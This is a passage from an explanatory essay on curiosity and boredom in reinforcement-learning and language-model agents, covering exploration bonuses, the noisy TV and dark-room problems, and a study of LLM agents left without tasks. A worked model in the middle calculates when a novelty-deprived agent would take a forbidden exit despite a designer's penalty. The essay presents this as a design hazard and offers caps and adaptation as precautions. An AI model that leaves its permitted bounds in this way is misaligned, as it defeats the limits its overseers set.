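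Counting visits is difficult in a video game because exactly the same screen rarely appears twice. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, got around this with a model that estimates how probable each screen is. If the model gives a screen probability p before training on it and p′ just afterwards, the screen's "pseudo-count" is p(1 − p′) / (p′ − p). A rise from 10 to 11 per cent gives a pseudo-count of 8.9, which means the screen is fairly familiar, while a rise from 10 to 28 per cent gives only 0.4. With a bonus based on pseudo-counts, an agent learned to move through 15 of the 24 rooms in the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, where most earlier agents had scored close to zero.

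Designers can also reward prediction error. The agent predicts what it will observe after an action, and the reward is the squared distance between the prediction and the observation. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on this reward alone in 54 simulated environments. In 75 per cent of the Atari games, one version still scored more points than an agent acting at random. The agents also learned to avoid dying, because death returned them to the start of the game, which they could already predict well.

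A third rule rewards learning progress, which is the agent's error before a new observation minus its error afterwards. The table compares the rewards under the three rules.

| Rule | New room the agent can learn to predict | Same room after 10,000 visits | Random static after 10,000 looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit count, 1/√n | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 if all static counts as one state, 1 if each pattern counts as new |
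| Prediction error | High | About 0 | Stays high |
| Learning progress | High while the agent is learning | About 0 | About 0 |

All three rules give almost no reward in a familiar, predictable room. They reward static differently, and the reward from the count-based rule depends on what the designer counts as new.

### The noisy television

Suppose a screen shows 200 dots, each of which turns black (0) or white (1) at random every moment. The agent's best prediction for each dot is 0.5, so its total squared error is 200 × 0.5² = 50, and it will still be 50 after a million looks. If the agent is rewarded for prediction error and has learned to predict the rest of its world, it gets almost no reward elsewhere, so it should keep watching the screen forever.

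Researchers call this the noisy TV problem. Burda and colleagues tested it in a simulated maze of nine rooms, with a reward only in the last one. Agents without a curiosity bonus never found the goal, while agents with one usually learned to reach it every time. They then added a television that the agent could switch to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently. These agents had the goal's reward as an alternative to the television, but they would have had none in a maze with no goal and nothing left to learn.

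A similar trap arose unplanned in Montezuma's Revenge. The game software sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, so an agent near a doorway could not predict which room it would be in next. The agent that earned a bonus for prediction errors kept moving back and forth between two rooms. It scored 400 points on average, compared with 8,152 for an agent with a bonus designed to avoid the problem.

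An agent rewarded for prediction error may not need to leave an empty room if it can flip a coin, because the unpredictable results would reward it even though it learns nothing from them. The McGill students also made their own stimulation, by whistling and singing, but random noise such as the hiss of an untuned radio would probably not have satisfied them for long.

### Keeping agents away from static

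Learning progress was an early answer to the noisy TV problem, since an agent makes no progress on static. But calculating it for large networks takes a lot of computation. Dubey and Griffiths (2017), in *A rational analysis of curiosity*, point out another weakness. If every task in the agent's world is too hard, it makes no progress on any of them. It then has nothing to be curious about, just as in an exhausted world, even if its world is full of new things.

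Another approach is to make the agent ignore anything it cannot affect. This works for a television that changes by itself, but *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes how the approach fails once the agent has a remote control, because the agent can then affect the static.

In random network distillation, the method Burda and colleagues used for their better agent in Montezuma's Revenge, a neural network with fixed, random settings turns each screen into a list of numbers, and the agent learns to predict those numbers. The same screen always produces the same list, so randomness in the game cannot keep the prediction error high. The error depends mainly on how many similar screens the agent has seen.

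With this bonus, Burda and colleagues' best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms, and its average score was well above the human average of 4,753. The method may still reward an agent for watching static, though, if every pattern of dots counts as new.

More recent methods try to separate noise from novelty directly. The 2021 paper on noisy televisions proposes estimating how much of the prediction error learning cannot remove, and giving the agent no reward for that part. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) has the agent work out after each event which aspects were unpredictable. The prediction model then receives that information, so the remaining error reflects only what the agent could learn.

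*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) proposes a reward based on how much the agent's cumulative prediction error improves. It tests this reward in a grid of 900 cells, half of which show 200 random dots like those in the example above. It compares the reward with prediction error, learning progress, visit counts and two versions of random network distillation. One version receives the agent's position and the other receives the dots, which separates the novelty of a place from the novelty of a picture. The main measure is how well the agent ends up predicting the 450 cells without random dots, so watching the dots does not improve its score.

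These methods address the problem that static can reward a novelty-seeking agent forever. They do not help an agent that has run out of things to learn, and they remove static as one of the few rewards it could still find.

Burda and colleagues found that once their agent had collected all the game points it could reliably get, it often jumped back and forth over a moving skull, walked between laser gates, or stepped on and off disappearing bridges. They suggest that these moments remained rare in its experience because they are hard to reach. The behaviour resembles that of bored volunteers who give themselves shocks, but nothing in the agent's reward corresponds to pain. It could take these risks for a small bonus, without any need that grows over time.

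### When the need grows while the agent waits

A count-based agent gets the same bonus for a new room whether it has waited an hour or a year. If opening a door carries a penalty of 15 and reveals one new room with a bonus of 1, the door is never worth opening. It might be worth opening if the agent had learned to expect 20 new rooms behind it.

An agent with a growing deficit is different. In the earlier model, where discomfort is the square of the deficit x, one unit of novelty is worth 2x − 1. If leaving costs 15 and brings one unit, the agent should leave when

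2x − 1 > 15, or x > 8.

If the deficit starts at zero and grows by one unit an hour, leaving breaks even after eight hours and is worthwhile after nine. The loss from leaving could be energy, points, or a penalty that the designer attached to a forbidden exit. Raising this loss to 1,000 only delays departure until the deficit passes 500.5, which takes about three weeks.

If the exit offers more novelty, the agent leaves sooner. Three units of novelty would reduce discomfort by x² − (x − 3)² = 6x − 9, which exceeds 15 once x passes 4. An agent that also considers future discomfort would leave even earlier.

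This result requires a deficit that keeps growing, without a cap that stops it too soon, and an exit the agent can reach. The agent must also have learned, or be able to predict, that the exit leads to something new. Without such an exit, the deficit makes the agent worse off by its own measure, and the agent can do nothing useful about it.

The table shows how a cap or adaptation changes the outcome when the exit brings one unit and carries a penalty of 15. In agents that adapt, the deficit shrinks by a fixed share each hour as the level they seek falls, then grows by one unit after another empty hour.

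| Agent | Deficit after 9 hours | Highest deficit | Highest worth of one unit | When it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap or adaptation | 9 | No limit | No limit | After 9 hours |
| Cap of 6 | 6 | 6 | 11 | Never |
| Adapts by 10% an hour | 6.1 | Approaches 10 | Approaches 19 | After 16 hours |
| Adapts by 20% an hour | 4.3 | Approaches 5 | Approaches 9 | Never |

Adaptation delays the agent's exit if it is slow and prevents it if it is faster. A cap also limits how large a penalty the designer needs. With a cap of 6, even unlimited novelty cannot reduce discomfort by more than 36 at once, so a penalty above 36 would stop an agent that considers only immediate relief from leaving. With the same cap, a penalty of 15 would not be enough if the exit offered three units of novelty, because they would reduce discomfort by 27.

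The deficit agent and the count-based agent therefore have opposite problems. The count-based agent gets the same reward for every new book in an endless library, but in an empty room it has less and less reason to act. The deficit agent eventually has enough books, but its reason to act keeps growing in the empty room.

### A learner that gets bored

Some agent designs include something called boredom, but it need not resemble a growing deficit. In *Boredom-driven curious learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients* (Yu, Chang and Kanai, 2018), boredom means that familiar outcomes lose their value.

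Yu and colleagues' agent has two predictors. A forward model predicts what will happen after a particular action, and a "meta-model" makes the same prediction without knowing which action the agent chose. The researchers compare the two to someone throwing a ball and a dog trying to catch it. As the dog learns where the throws usually land, the thrower has to try something new to keep the game interesting.

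The agent earns a reward when the gap between the two predictions shrinks. Suppose a right turn always leads to the same room, and the meta-model gives that room a probability of q. The gap after a right turn is log₂(1/q) bits. If q rises from 0.25 to 0.5 as the meta-model learns, the gap falls from 2 bits to 1, and the agent earns a reward of 1. Once q stops changing, the agent earns nothing more for turning right.

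Yu and colleagues tested the agent in a simulated landscape with a valley that drew it in and hills that pushed it away. They ran each version of the agent 128 times, with 30,000 steps per run to gather experience. The boredom-driven agent learned to predict the landscape better than one rewarded for ordinary learning progress, and the difference was very unlikely to be due to chance. An agent moving at random tended to get stuck in the valley.

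The simulator had no randomness, so the experiment does not show whether boredom would make an agent stop watching a noisy television. The agent also never ran out of things to learn. If it had, its reward would have fallen to about zero, with no growing distress. Yu and colleagues note that an agent in this position might simply stop acting to save energy, or might try to develop new behaviour. They designed theirs to do the latter, whereas the same choice in people would need explaining.

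### The dark-room problem

Free-energy minimisation, a theory of the brain, proposes that living things act to keep surprise low. Critics ask why people do not then find a dark, unchanging room and stay there. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses this objection through a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher.

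The usual reply is that surprise depends on what a creature expects. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* argues that most agents would find being shut in a dark room highly surprising and would therefore avoid it. Suppose a person expects to spend one hour in 1,000 in a dark, silent room. Being in one would carry log₂(1,000), or about 10 bits, of surprise. For a bat that expects to spend half its time in the dark, the surprise would be only 1 bit. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* likewise suggests that a dark room might suit a bat better than a human.

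But if the agent's expectations can change, the reply gets weaker the longer the agent stays. An agent that comes to expect darkness nine hours out of ten will have only 0.15 bits of surprise there, and so little reason to leave. If the designer fixes its expectations, the surprise never falls and the agent always has a reason to leave, though that reason does not necessarily get stronger.

Avoiding a dark room is also not the same as seeking novelty, since a person might leave it for a familiar kitchen and stay there. Theorists therefore need a separate explanation for exploration, and some assign extra value to actions that are likely to reduce uncertainty. This extra value would disappear in a world with nothing left to learn, much as learning progress does.

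The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith still presses the objection, according to the review *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*. He thinks the limited appeal of a dark room shows that perception and action do more than reduce surprise. The review answers, as others do, that surprise is always relative to a particular creature's model of the world.

That answer is logically sound, but it can explain almost any behaviour unless researchers establish the creature's expectations independently. They could say that a student who left the McGill cubicle expected more variety and that one who stayed expected less. *The Problems with Prediction* treats the dark-room problem as several concerns, including whether such a broad theory has empirical content and whether it can explain exploration. The difficulty is smaller for an artificial agent because its designer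 can inspect or set its expectations before it enters the room.

### Language models left without a task

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. When it can use tools and act repeatedly, researchers call it an agent. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six such models three times each without giving them a task. Each run lasted ten cycles, and the model began each new cycle with its last response and its earlier notes. It could store memories and send messages to a human operator, who mostly just replied.

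All 18 runs produced organised activity, which Szeider sorted into three types.

| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Philosophy about itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

In one project, o3 designed a search algorithm based on the behaviour of ant colonies, with "negative pheromones" that steer simulated ants away from bad routes. In one self-experiment, Gemini predicted that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator, but it read its notes first.

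The instructions explain much of this behavior, though it could look like curiosity in agents with nothing to do. The model read that it was an agent "designed for continuous exploration" and that it "must proactively choose what to explore". Orne would have called these words demand characteristics. A model that follows instructions well should explore after reading them, whether or not it has anything resembling a drive.

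The models were also not deprived of novelty. They could write about any subject in their training data, and most of them asked the operator questions. Szeider did not compare cycles with more and less new material, or check whether supplying it reduced later exploration. The study therefore did not test whether the urge to explore grows with deprivation and subsides once satisfied, as a drive does.

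The set-up also had no obvious place for a deficit to build up. Each cycle began as soon as the last one ended, so the model had no idle time. The runs did not retrain the model, so earlier cycles could affect it only through its message history and stored notes. A model could write "I am bored" in those notes and then act on the words, but it could have learned that pattern from human stories.

Szeider does not claim that the models were conscious and attributes the behaviour mainly to training data. The differences between models support this explanation, since GPT-5 always started projects and Claude Opus 4.1 always turned to philosophy under the same instructions. But the study ran each model only three times, and newer models may behave differently.

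No agent asked for more capabilities, complained about its tools or tried to continue beyond its session. That is mildly reassuring about these models in these conditions. But the agents had plenty to write about and no tools for acting outside the system, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what an agent would do if it had a growing deficit and the means to act outside the system.

A better test would remove any mention of exploration from the instructions and give agents the same page to read for 5, 50 or 500 cycles. The experimenter could then offer a new page in exchange for something, such as points on a later task. If agents have a drive for novelty, they should give up more after more cycles, and less for a while after reading several new pages. A comparison group should be told a false number of cycles. If the amount these agents gave up depended on the number they were told rather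 than the actual number, they would probably be imitating familiar stories about boredom.

### What designers could learn from the cubicle

Human studies suggest that variety and interest are different. Seiler's participants preferred the button with more varied pictures but still became very bored. A designer who wants an agent to explore as people do should therefore not reward unpredictability alone.

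Dubey and Griffiths propose that people are curious about whatever would most improve their ability to respond in future. In their model, curiosity about something equals p × e^(−h), where p is the chance of needing it later and h is the number of past exposures. If p is the same for everything, curiosity is highest for new things and falls by about 95 per cent after three exposures. If people are more likely to need what they meet often, curiosity peaks at moderate familiarity.

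Dubey and Griffiths tested their model with 298 people and 40 trivia questions. Participants could wait ten seconds to see an answer, and later earned money for answering ten of the questions. Some knew that the paid questions would be chosen at random, while others knew that questions they felt confident about were more likely to be chosen. They report that the relationship between curiosity and confidence depended on how the paid questions were chosen, as the model predicted. An agent with a similar kind of curiosity would ignore static, because watching it would not prepare the agent for anything.

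The bored students in Maastricht mostly chose birdsong over the screaming pig, which suggests that a designer who gives an agent a growing deficit could, as another precaution, provide harmless novelty inside its permitted surroundings. In the model above, one free unit of novelty every two hours would roughly double the time before the agent had a reason to leave, and one every hour would keep the deficit from growing.

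Other findings from the cubicle apply less easily to artificial agents. People felt fear, loneliness and back pain, and they slept through much of the first day. They also worried about quitting early and wanted to know how much time was left. An agent has no counterpart to any of these unless its design or training supplies one. The fact that about a third of volunteers left isolation experiments early is therefore no basis for predicting how many agents would leave an empty world.

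People may also lose the will to seek anything, as some prisoners seem to after weeks in solitary confinement. Wu (2015), in *Computational Curiosity*, observes that most learning programs are always "enthusiastic to learn" and assume there is something to be learned. A count-based agent may become as inactive as a withdrawn prisoner, but only because its bonus is now too small to outweigh the penalty for moving. If a new room appeared, the agent would collect the full bonus at once, whereas a prisoner might stay in his cell even with the door open.
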